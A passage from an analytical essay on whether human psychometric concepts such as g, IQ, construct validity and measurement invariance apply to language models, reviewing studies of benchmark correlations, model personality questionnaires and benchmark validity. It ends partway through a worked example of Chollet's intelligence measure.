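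In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a single strong factor. They analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They see this as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

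### Later models are better at everything

In a sample that mixes early and recent language models, progress alone would make benchmark scores correlate, because recent models do better than early ones at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of mixed ages, because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. He compiled a table of published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half of the entries were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. For these models, the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance.

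He then fitted a straight line for each benchmark, predicting a model's score from its release date, and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Release date explained between 47 per cent of the variance (school maths) and 72 per cent (graduate-level science), which is enough to produce a large general factor on its own. If date explained 60 per cent of the variance in every benchmark and nothing else connected them, each pair would correlate at 0.6, and the first component of five benchmarks would explain 68 per cent of their total variance.

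After the correction, all ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still explained 77 per cent of the variance. A model that is ahead of its time on one benchmark therefore tends to be ahead on the others, which is good evidence that progress over time isn't the whole explanation. But the correction is rough because it assumes that progress follows a straight line, and Krakauer found that the best scores on three of the five benchmarks fit an S-shaped curve better. Any shared progress that a straight line misses stays in the corrected scores and can still create correlations.

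The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker. He grouped the models by release period and analysed each group separately, this time with four benchmarks. The first component explained 92 per cent of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent for those from the following six months, and 64 per cent for those released since September 2024. He suggests that developers began to specialise, for instance by training some models to reason at length before answering.

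The 64 per cent comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for his usual significance test. He did run the test on a larger group of seven models, repeatedly shuffling their scores within each benchmark to remove any real correlation between benchmarks. In one out of 20 shuffles, the first component still explained 64 per cent or more of the variance. With four models, this would happen by chance more often.

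The evidence for the earlier part of the decline is somewhat better. Across all five benchmarks, the share fell from 92 per cent in the period to March 2024 to 77 per cent in the next six months, with seven models in each group. That is still a very small sample, and average scores rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the same periods. As scores approach the maximum, differences between models shrink and correlations tend to weaken, even without specialisation.

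Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. When he removed the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 correlations became negative, and the average of all 10 was −0.24. Removing the component would produce almost exactly this average through arithmetic alone. The five benchmarks contribute nearly equally to the first component, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's average from its five scores. Each model's five remainders then add up to about zero, so positive ones have to be offset by negative ones. When K such remainders have equal variance, their average correlation is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five benchmarks.

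So the negative average is not evidence of a trade-off. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition maths still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school maths with programming at 0.53, so there may be narrower clusters of ability beneath the general factor, as there are in people.

### Larger models are better at everything

A language model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and the general factor across 577 models of known size, after excluding two extremely large ones. This correlation leaves about 70 per cent of the variance in the general factor unexplained. Most of the improvement came between 100 million and 10 billion parameters, and scores rose only gradually after that.

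Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is just a proxy for model size. He used a larger sample of 4,395 models and their scores on 19 kinds of puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard, including detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between puzzles was 0.64. When he removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average fell to 0.48, and the largest dimension's share of the variation in scores fell from about 62 to 49 per cent. Size therefore explains some of the general factor. But 0.48 is about the average correlation between human tests, so the remaining pattern is about as strong as the one that led Spearman to propose *g*.

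Kearns bases his case for a complete explanation on a comparison of statistical models. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that all the factors explained together. He then added size to the analysis and assumed an S-shaped relation between ability and score instead of a straight line. This gave three main factors, with shares of 41, 36 and 14 per cent, in place of the dominant one. He takes this to show that the general factor was an illusion.

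However, Kearns also ran a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three main factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent. So the curve broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. A break-up would not rule out a general factor either, because human test scores also separate into broad abilities, and the CHC model still places *g* above them.

Explaining the factor by model size also would not obviously make it less real. Developers can train larger versions of a model to see whether all its abilities improve, whereas psychologists can't enlarge a person's brain. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of Google's PaLM 2 that compared versions with about 4, 7, 10 and 16 billion parameters on 27 benchmarks. Performance improved with size, though not at the same rate on every benchmark. This is more direct evidence of a common cause than anything available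 for *g* in humans.

A common cause of this kind needn't be a single mental ability. A larger model can store more facts about history and more methods for solving equations, so its scores in both subjects would rise together even if neither kind of knowledge helped with the other.

### Shared ancestry and familiar tests

Factor analysis treats test-takers as separate cases, but many language models are related because developers often make new ones by training an existing model further or merging it with another. Removing models with similar names, as Ilić and Gignac did, doesn't solve this problem, since a derived model can have any name.

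If 600 models all descended from six originals and had changed little since, the correlations would effectively rest on six cases, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.73 statistically from zero. The real sample was surely more varied, but nobody knows how many independent models it was equivalent to. Ilić and Gignac reply that models can also differ in training time, data and many technical settings, and that their strictest sample discarded 85 per cent of the original models.

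Their summary figures suggest a related problem. On the US history test, the mean score was 65 per cent but the median was 79. The kurtosis, a number that describes the shape of a distribution, was −1.64. Evenly spread scores would give −1.2, and two equal spikes would give −2. So the models probably formed two groups, one scoring high and one closer to the 25 per cent that guessing produces. Most of the knowledge and reading tests had similar figures. Whatever separates the two groups would raise or lower scores on all these tests together, and it could be something as basic as the ability to handle multiple-choice questions.

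Krakauer also points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and share the same basic design, the transformer. These shared features can't by themselves explain why some models score higher than others. But a developer who gathers more and better text from the internet will get more law, medicine and maths at the same time. This is close to Thomson's account of *g*, in which tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of components.

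Benchmark scores also correlate because developers work to raise their scores on the benchmarks they know people look at. Krakauer notes that human testing has no such feedback loop. Students prepare for exams, but nobody redesigns the students between exams. A developer with enough money and skill can work on all the famous benchmarks at once, and its models will then outscore others on all of them. Such a lead may reflect what Gignac and Szodorai call artificial achievement rather than an ability to solve new problems.

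The benchmarks are also alike. The database Ilić and Gignac used had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed, so they called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence".

Haznitrama and colleagues compared tests that are less alike. They gave ten models a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of fluid reasoning in which the test-taker completes a grid of figures. Such tests are among the best single measures of *g* in people. In the models, scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. A test that is central to human *g* may therefore be nearly irrelevant to the general factor in models. But ten models are too few for a precise estimate, and the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

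The models also generally did better with symbols in text than with pictures. People did better with pictures, solving 81 per cent of the picture puzzles in an earlier study, while the small groups that took the text version solved only about 44 per cent. However, when Haznitrama and colleagues averaged scores on the matrices with scores on tests of working memory and mental flexibility, the combined score correlated with the standard benchmarks at 0.86. So the general factor does extend beyond the usual benchmarks, but perhaps not to every kind of task.

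### The football quotient

A general factor can depend heavily on who takes the tests. A hypothetical "football quotient", scored like an IQ, could combine a written exam on the rules and tactics of football with practical tests of dribbling, passing and shooting. Among people, the two parts would probably correlate, because those who play a lot of football also tend to learn the rules. A language model might do better than almost everyone on the written exam, but it can't attempt the practical tests because it has no body. A trained monkey would fail the exam but might do reasonably well on the practical tests.

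If only language models took these tests, factor analysis would not reveal the problem. Every model would score zero on the practical part, and correlations with a constant score are undefined, so the researcher would have to leave that part out. The remaining written tests could still yield a strong general factor. If the sample also included robots built to play football, the written and practical scores would probably correlate negatively, since the language models would do well on the written part and the robots on the practical part.

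The missing ability can also be mental. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in a sample scored zero on this ability, the gap would have no effect on the general factor.

People's abilities may correlate partly because nearly everyone has basic features such as eyes, a body and a lasting memory. Developers can include or leave out each of these when they build an AI system. One reply is that more computing power and data tend to improve almost every ability, so they could serve as *g* in machines. A capable enough language model might also write the software for a football-playing robot, so that practical skill would start to improve along with other abilities. This prediction seems plausible, but existing factor analyses can't confirm it because they don't include such practical tasks.

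The phrase "general intelligence" is also ambiguous. In debates about AI, it usually means a high level of ability across many tasks. Ilić and Gignac use it for the tendency of models that are better at one task to be better at others, which can exist at any level of ability. The models they tested solved only 18 per cent of the school maths problems on average and still had a strong general factor. If every model answered every question on every benchmark correctly, there would be no general factor, because their scores would not differ and so could not be correlated.

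The strength of the factor is therefore a poor guide to how close AI is to human-level ability. Krakauer concludes from the factor's apparent weakening that AI is not developing towards artificial general intelligence. But average scores on his benchmarks rose by 21 percentage points over the same period, so the models improved overall while becoming less alike in their strengths.

### Prediction without a cause

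The general factor can be useful for prediction even if it is only a statistical summary. Kovacs and Conway defend IQ this way, and the same defence works for AI models.

Kearns describes a 2024 study by Ruan and colleagues that reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three components, the first of which explained about 80 per cent of the variance. They used these components to predict models' performance on other, more complex tasks. Their predictions for stronger models used only results from weaker ones, but were still more accurate than predictions based on the number of parameters or the amount of computation used in training.

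Kearns ran a similar test. He summarised the scores on 18 of his 19 kinds of puzzle in five components. He then used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the remaining kind to learn how the components related to it, and predicted the top 20 per cent. He repeated this for each kind of puzzle in turn. The average squared error was 1.47, compared with 3.56 for predictions from size alone, and the components did better than size on all 19 kinds. His own method had an average error of 1.16, but its advantage over the components was not statistically significant.

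These results count against his claim that the general factor is a proxy for size, because a mere proxy shouldn't predict new scores better than size does. The comparison is imperfect because Kearns used five components, not only the first. But in the example he shows in detail, only the first had a noticeable relation to the hidden puzzle. The number of parameters also doesn't measure how much data a model learned from or how good the data were, both of which probably affect benchmark scores.

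A single score can therefore help someone choose between models for an untested task, and combined indices such as Epoch AI's depend on this. The prediction is most reliable when the new task resembles the old ones. All 19 of Kearns's puzzles were multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark, so his test shows that the components carry over to another puzzle of that kind, but not that they carry over to other kinds of task, such as a picture test.

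## What would make a human test valid for an AI system

A score can help someone choose a model for a task even if nobody knows what the score measures. In spring 2026, the leading model on TrackingAI's offline test scored 130. Saying that this model has an IQ of 130 is a stronger claim, because it implies that the score means the same thing for the model as it does for a person. Whether the model's answers support this claim is a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the intended construct.

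Psychologists have never agreed on what this evidence should look like. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three influential accounts and defends the oldest as the best suited to language models. There is also a good case for each of the other two.

### Three accounts of validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observations. They called these relations a nomological network. Reasoning, for example, tends to go with a good working memory, helps with logic puzzles and number sequences, and has little to do with emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is valid if its scores correlate with other scores where, and only where, this theory predicts they will.

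On this account, an IQ of 130 means that a person will probably do well on other reasoning tests, hold a lot in mind at once and learn quickly. Freiesleben suggests the CHC model as the first network to try on AI. Citing Hendrycks and colleagues, among others, he notes that a model could score extremely high on reasoning but very low on working memory, which would not fit the network. Hendrycks and colleagues found a milder mismatch in GPT-5. One lopsided profile wouldn't refute the claim that the network applies to AI, since some people have lopsided profiles too. But if the two abilities turned out to be unrelated across many models, "reasoning" would mean something different in models than in people, and so would an IQ based on it.

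Samuel Messick (1989) and later Michael Kane shifted attention from the test to the conclusions people draw from it. They held that evidence must justify a particular interpretation or use of a score. Warne's view that validity is a property of a particular use belongs to this tradition.

On this account, the claim about the model becomes a chain of smaller claims that the software marked the answers correctly, that the model would do about as well on other puzzles of the same kind, that a score of 130 puts it above the same share of people as it would a human test-taker, and that this rank is a good reason for some decision, such as letting the model check tax returns. Each claim needs its own evidence, and TrackingAI's odd score of 73 for GPT-5.4 Pro suggests that even the first can be false. This account also covers harm from misuse of a score, which the others leave out. Freiesleben objects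 that it does little to explain what reasoning is, and notes that Kane himself thought claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them. This objection matters much more to a scientist who wants to know whether models reason than to a tax office.

In 2004, Denny Borsboom and his colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this standard because temperature exists and differences in it cause differences in the readings.

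An IQ can't be the attribute the test measures, because it is a rank and doesn't cause anyone's score. The attribute could be general intelligence or something narrower, such as fluid reasoning. For the test to be a valid measure of that attribute in models, models would have to differ in it, and those differences would have to cause the differences in their scores. This standard is hard to meet for people too. If Kovacs and Conway are right that *g* is only an index, which summarizes test scores but doesn't cause them, an IQ test isn't a valid measure of general intelligence in anyone, though parts of it might still measure fluid reasoning.

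Freiesleben thinks the standard is too demanding for AI research. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. Researchers who look for mechanisms inside models have mostly found narrow ones, such as those for addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Defining reasoning as the behaviour itself would give up the causal part of the standard, because solving one kind of puzzle doesn't cause a system to solve another, and what remains would be much like a network.

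Borsboom's side has a strong counterargument: "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary benchmark called IntelliBench. Its makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on it also do well on older benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing. If the older benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the correlation is evidence *against* the new one. All of them might simply reflect model size and the amount of training data.

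A good network of predicted correlations also lists scores that shouldn't correlate, so a test that correlates with everything would fail. But passing that check doesn't show what causes the scores. The causal standard is easier to apply to models than to people. Psychologists needed decades of experiments to establish that working memory is distinct from short-term memory, whereas AI researchers can alter a model's training data or parameters and see whether its scores change as their theory predicts. A network is the best way to define "reasoning" before testing begins, but these experiments would be much better evidence than more correlations.

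### Same total, different abilities

Whichever account one prefers, an IQ of 130 compares a model with people, so the test has to work the same way in both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. They usually study it with a simple equation for each item on a test:

X = a + b·ξ + e

X is the score on the item and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the test-taker's ability. The loading, b, is the number of points that the item score rises for each extra unit of ability. The intercept, a, is the expected score at an ability of zero, so an item with a higher intercept is easier. The last term, e, is random error. Sühr and colleagues quote a strict definition of invariance from William Meredith:

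F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

F is the distribution of scores. In words, if you already know a test-taker's ability, learning which group they belong to shouldn't change your prediction of their score.

Psychologists check this in stages. The weakest condition is equal structure, which means the same items measure the same abilities in both groups. This condition fails if a set of puzzles measures reasoning in people, but in models half of the puzzles measure reasoning and the other half measure reading. The next condition is equal loadings, which means an extra unit of ability raises the expected score on a given item by the same amount in both groups. Researchers can then compare how abilities relate to one another in people and in models, but not the two groups' levels of ability. Comparing levels also requires equal intercepts, which means people and models of equal ability have the same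 expected score on every item. A claim that a model has an IQ of 130 needs all three conditions because it compares the model's level of ability with people's.

A test can go wrong by measuring different abilities in people and in models. Suppose a test has three puzzles, each worth up to 10 points. In people, the score on each puzzle depends only on reasoning (R) and equals 2 + R. In models, the score depends a little on reasoning but mostly on memory of published puzzles (M), and equals 2 + 0.2R + 0.8M.

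| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (R) | 5 | 1 |
| Memory of published puzzles (M) | 0 | 6 |
| Score on each puzzle | 7 | 7 |
| Total on the three puzzles | 21 | 21 |
| Total on three new puzzles | 21 | 6.6 |

A psychologist who used the human formula to work backwards from the total would calculate R = (21 − 6)/3 = 5 in both cases, which is right for the person but five times too high for the model. The psychologist couldn't detect the mistake from the total alone. It would show up only on new puzzles, where the model's memory is useless, or if someone improved the model's reasoning by one unit and its total rose by 0.6 points instead of 3.

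Unequal intercepts can mislead even without memorisation. Suppose reasoning has the same loading in both groups, but the models get the puzzles in words, and the descriptions give away part of the solution. This adds 2 points per puzzle, raising the models' intercept from 2 to 4. A model with R = 3 then scores 4 + 3 = 7 on each puzzle and ties with the person whose R is 5. Comparisons among models would still be fair, since they all get the same 2 extra points.

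Unequal intercepts also occur in real data. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a model answered survey items in the role of many invented people, and the researchers placed its answers on a scale calibrated with real people's answers. Relative to the other items, two items about malware were 1.8 logits harder for the model than for people. A logit is a unit for the odds of a response, and on a yes/no item this shift would lower a 50 per cent chance of a yes to about 14 per cent.

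### The argument against human tests

Sühr and colleagues, who revised their paper in May 2026, want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests altogether. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A psychological test is more than a set of questions. Its makers choose the items and the scoring rules to fit a particular population.
2. Outside that population, a score keeps its meaning only if the test still relates to the trait in the same way.
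3. Language models do not belong to the population, and the traits themselves come from a theory of human beings, who have bodies and social lives.
4. Researchers who give models human tests rarely check whether the relation still holds, and where somebody has checked, it has failed.
5. A model's score is therefore not good evidence that it has the human trait.
6. Researchers should develop tests specifically for AI instead.

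The first two premises are standard in psychology. Nobody would give the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to young children and take the result at face value.

The third is partly debatable, because although models clearly weren't in the reference sample, it doesn't follow that human constructs are the wrong ones for them. Freiesleben defends starting with human constructs because the theory behind them is mature and because people will understand a claim that a model "reasons" as they would for a person. He accepts that the network for models may turn out different. His reply is reasonable for an ability such as continuing a number sequence, which doesn't require a body, but less convincing for a questionnaire item about enjoying parties.

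Sühr and colleagues compare testing a model to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. The comparison fits personality tests well, because it is uncertain whether a model has a personality to measure. It fits puzzle tests less well, because the model does solve the puzzles, and the uncertainty is about how it solves them and what else it can do.

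They call the usual interpretation an "ontological error", but their premises don support so strong a claim. If nobody has shown that a test works in models, the claim that a model has the trait it is meant to measure is unsupported, though it might still be true. Elsewhere they write, more carefully, that researchers can't prove that models lack a personality and can only ask whether the human theory explains the variation in the models' answers.

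### Models that agree with everything

The evidence for the fourth premise comes mainly from personality questionnaires. These usually include pairs of opposite items, so someone who agrees with one should disagree with the other. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agreed with both. On a five-point scale, the tendency to agree regardless of content was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while the average among a million people was close to zero. GPT-4's figure was high but within the human range, as about one person in nine had a higher one. When the models played a range of characters, their answers to a second questionnaire didn't sort into the five traits that appear in human data, so they failed to meet equal structure, the weakest condition for invariance.

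The later paper gives the example of an item that says the test-taker is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, and the trait accounted for about 6 per cent.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 100 runs all came from one model. The 470 people presumably differed in open-mindedness, but there is no reason to think the model's personality changed from run to run, so we wouldn't expect random differences between runs to correspond to human traits. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable.

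Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, avoid this problem by treating each of 56 models as one respondent. They assume that every answer reflects a trait, a general leaning towards one end of the scale, and some noise. Reversed items separate the first two. If F is a respondent's average answer to the normal items, V the average answer to the reversed ones, and 3 the midpoint of the scale, then:

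trait = 3 + ½(F − V)

bias = ½(F + V) − 3

A model that answers 4 to every item has a bias of 1 and a trait score of exactly 3. It looks like a person with an average personality, even though its answers don't depend on the questions. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item.

Among people, F and V should correlate negatively, because someone who agrees that they worry a lot will usually deny that they keep calm. The correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in a sample of 20,993 people, but from +0.61 to +0.81 among the models. Meyer and colleagues calculated that bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of those between people. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, had about half the average bias of the open ones across the questionnaires and tasks, so bias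 does shrink in better models.

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), by contrast, argues that conventional factor analysis is the wrong check for models, and that scores need only be reliable and correlate as expected with other tests and with behaviour. Larger models further trained to follow instructions did better on these criteria. But the data came from models playing assigned characters, and a model that can act shy when told to may not have a personality of its own.

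Tests can also correlate with one another without predicting how a model behaves. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores correlated as theory predicts, so a small network made up only of questionnaires would have passed. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women and recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users. The models with lower scores for sexism and racism didn't behave better on these tasks, and in some comparisons they behaved worse. A network for AI therefore has to include how models behave outside tests.

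### From personality to puzzles

Much of this doesn't carry over to ability tests. A model can't raise its score on the Mensa puzzles by agreeing with them. If the correct answers are evenly spread over the six options, always choosing the first one scores the same as guessing. A questionnaire relies on a model's description of itself, which may be wrong, whereas a puzzle has the model do the task. Meyer and colleagues say that they covered only personality and attitudes to risk and that other domains remain untested.

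Sensitivity to the form of a question is more likely to carry over. Jung and colleagues found that small changes in wording had little effect on models' answers, but that reversing the order of the options made some models much less consistent. According to Sühr and colleagues, the order of the options also affects models' accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests. Reordering the options, which barely affects people, could therefore change a model's IQ score.

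The most relevant evidence is about which questions are hard. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, though the extent varies widely between subjects and tests. It also cites a study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 items from a national exam in Brazil.

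If every puzzle is easier for models than for people by a similar amount, the models may simply be better at the subject, which is consistent with invariance. A different order of difficulty is evidence against it. Suppose that 80 per cent of people solve puzzle A and 40 per cent solve puzzle B, while 40 per cent of models solve A and 80 per cent solve B. If both puzzles measure a single ability and have equal loadings, no difference in that ability can explain the reversal, so at least one intercept must differ between people and models. A test-maker could then raise the models' average IQ by adding puzzles like B, or lower it by adding puzzles like A.

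There are also hints that abilities are structured differently in AI systems than in people. Ilić and Gignac's attempt to group benchmarks into CHC abilities failed, and in Haznitrama and colleagues' small sample, picture matrices had almost no correlation with standard benchmarks. Neither study properly tested invariance, which requires giving people and models the same items. The personality studies therefore show that human tests don't automatically work for AI, but they don't show that IQ tests fail. Anyone who says a model has an IQ of 130 still has to supply evidence that the test is valid for models.

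### Tests made for AI

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should build tests specifically for AI. That follows only if such tests would be more valid, and many existing benchmarks have the same problem even though they were made for AI.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the validity of benchmarks for language models. Twenty-nine experts assessed 445 articles, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A keyword search, a language model and then human reviewers had narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading AI conferences to these 445.

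About 78 per cent of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27 per cent relied partly on whatever questions were easy to get, which can bias results in ways that are hard to notice. For example, the AIME, a maths competition for school pupils, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles large numbers.

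These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgment. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that appeared only on company websites. Still, the 16 per cent figure would have to be far too low for the true figure to be acceptable.

A benchmark's total score can be arbitrary even when its questions are good. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that gained 5 percentage points in law and lost 25 in chemistry would answer about 12 more questions correctly overall, but calling it more intelligent would be odd.

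Sühr and colleagues also discuss Moritz Hardt's defence of benchmarks: they rank models reliably even if the scores themselves mean little. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this defence for models that have learned from the same data. But people and language models have learned from different data, so a model that beats people on one test may not beat them on another, even if the tests look similar.

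### Judging machines as we judge people

People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and what problems they solve, and did so long before anyone had heard of measurement invariance. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that the same standard should apply to machines. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that some AI systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" when compared with humans fairly and without bias in favour of humans.

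They look for three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence rather than relying on a single test, as Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. They think the best language models have reached the first two tiers.

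Their argument works well against anyone who accepts a performance as proof of intelligence in a person but dismisses the same performance in a machine only because it is a machine. It also weakens Borsboom's demand for an inner attribute, since nobody checks for one in other people in everyday life either.

Even in a fair comparison, the same score can support different conclusions about a person and a model. If a stranger wins a medal in a maths olympiad, we also assume, without testing them, that they can read a clock and will remember tomorrow what we tell them today, because nearly everyone who can do the first can do the others. The same doesn't hold for models, since GPT-5.5 often misreads clocks and GPT-5 couldn't retain new memories. A medal is as good evidence of mathematical ability in a model as in a person, but it is much worse evidence of the model's other abilities, because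 the wider inference relies on facts about humans.

This matters less when the direct evidence is broader. Someone who has watched a model write, program, prove theorems and plan a project doesn't need to infer these abilities from a puzzle score. So Chen and colleagues' approach supports the claim that a model has many human-level abilities better than it supports the claim that a model has an IQ of 130, which rests on a single narrow test.

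Confusing the two can cause harm. Sühr and colleagues worry that news of models passing the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise, leads people to trust the models with legal work. They mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. A human who passes the exam might also be a bad lawyer, but would be unlikely to invent precedents without noticing.

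### What a validation study would look like

For some purposes, a test only needs to predict how well a model will do a job. Freiesleben gives the example of choosing a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. This makes sense only if models with higher scores fill in forms better, which anyone can check by having several models fill in the same forms. Researchers could run this kind of check for many jobs, much faster than psychologists can follow people through their careers.

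A test can predict well among models and still mislead when someone reads its scores in the human way. Suppose that the share of tax forms that people complete correctly is 10 + 0.6 × IQ, in per cent, and that for models it is 20 + 0.3 × IQ. These formulas are invented, but they show the problem:

| IQ score | Forms correct, people | Forms correct, models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 50% |
| 130 | 88% | 59% |

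Models with higher scores do better, so the test is useful for choosing between them. But an employer who expected a model with an IQ of 130 to work as well as a person with an IQ of 130 would overestimate its performance by 29 percentage points. To interpret a model's score like a person's, the relationship between scores and performance must be the same for models and people, both on tax forms and on a good sample of other work.

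A study that could support the human reading would first have to define a single test-taker. The most sensible choice is probably a separately trained model with fixed settings, which excludes hundreds of near-copies. Few organisations train large models from scratch, so the sample would be small, and estimating dozens of loadings and intercepts normally takes hundreds of test-takers. Sample size may be the hardest practical problem. Sühr and colleagues list it as an open question for tests designed for AI too, and add that models change so quickly that any sample is soon out of date.

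The researchers would write new puzzles for each CHC ability, keep them offline, and give the same ones to people and models, some in words and some as pictures. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes part of this method, treating a pool of models as a class of students and comparing how hard each question is for them with how hard it is for real students. A full study would also compare factor loadings and drop the puzzles that function differently in the two groups. If few puzzles were left, the comparison with people would have failed.

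The researchers would next run the experiments that Borsboom's account requires. They could train a copy of a model on the format of the puzzles without teaching it the rules behind them. If its IQ rose by 15 points while its performance on other reasoning tasks stayed the same, much of the score would reflect familiarity with the format. They could also limit how long a model may work on each answer, which should lower its reasoning scores more than its vocabulary scores. Sühr and colleagues also mention giving every model extra training on the test task before comparing them, so that none has an advantage from more practice.

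Finally, the researchers would use the scores to predict how well later models will do at real work, compared with people who have the same scores. Sühr and colleagues borrow Meehl's idea that a good study puts its theory in "grave danger". Predicting a high correlation with other benchmarks puts the theory in little danger, since nearly all benchmarks correlate. It is far riskier to predict that a model and a person with equal scores will do equally well at a new job, so success would be stronger evidence that the test is valid.

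If such a prediction failed, the researchers would have to decide whether the puzzles were bad or the human network did not fit machines. Freiesleben thinks they should often suspect the test first, because benchmark design is still immature. This is sensible for now, but if every failure counted against the test, nothing could count against the idea that models have human-like intelligence. So the researchers would need to say before they start which results would make them give up the comparison with people.

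## Whether a high score shows learning ability or acquired skill

A model can do well on a test because it is good at solving unfamiliar problems, or because it has practised many similar ones. The difference is unimportant to someone who only wants the practised task done, but it affects how well the model's score predicts its performance on a new kind of work, because practice at one task may not help with another.

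Gignac and Szodorai build this difference into their definitions. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" through perception and thought, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity in a machine that uses algorithms instead. A task is novel if the test-taker has had no exposure to it and, ideally, doesn't even know what type of question to expect. Achievement is success in a particular subject after teaching or practice, and expertise is mastery gained through extensive practice. Developers often train AI systems on the content of the tests used to measure them, so Gignac and Szodorai call the results artificial achievement. In early 2024 they saw far less evidence of artificial intelligence as they define it.

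### Learning as efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, goes further and counts past learning as a cost. He regards skill as only the product of intelligence, since a developer can buy any amount of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. In simplified form, each task adds this much to a system's intelligence:

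skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet also weights each task by how much we value it, and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

He defines the terms using the shortest computer program that solves the task. Prior knowledge is the share of this program that the system's starting state already supplies. Experience, measured on the same scale, is the relevant information that the system meets during practice and has not yet absorbed. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the program that would still be missing given both the starting system and the shortest program that solves the practice problems perfectly.

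Suppose that two systems learn the same card game and both end up winning 80 per cent of their games, but A has played 20 practice games and B two million. With invented values, the calculation might look like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prior knowledge | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Result | 1.0 | 0.1 |

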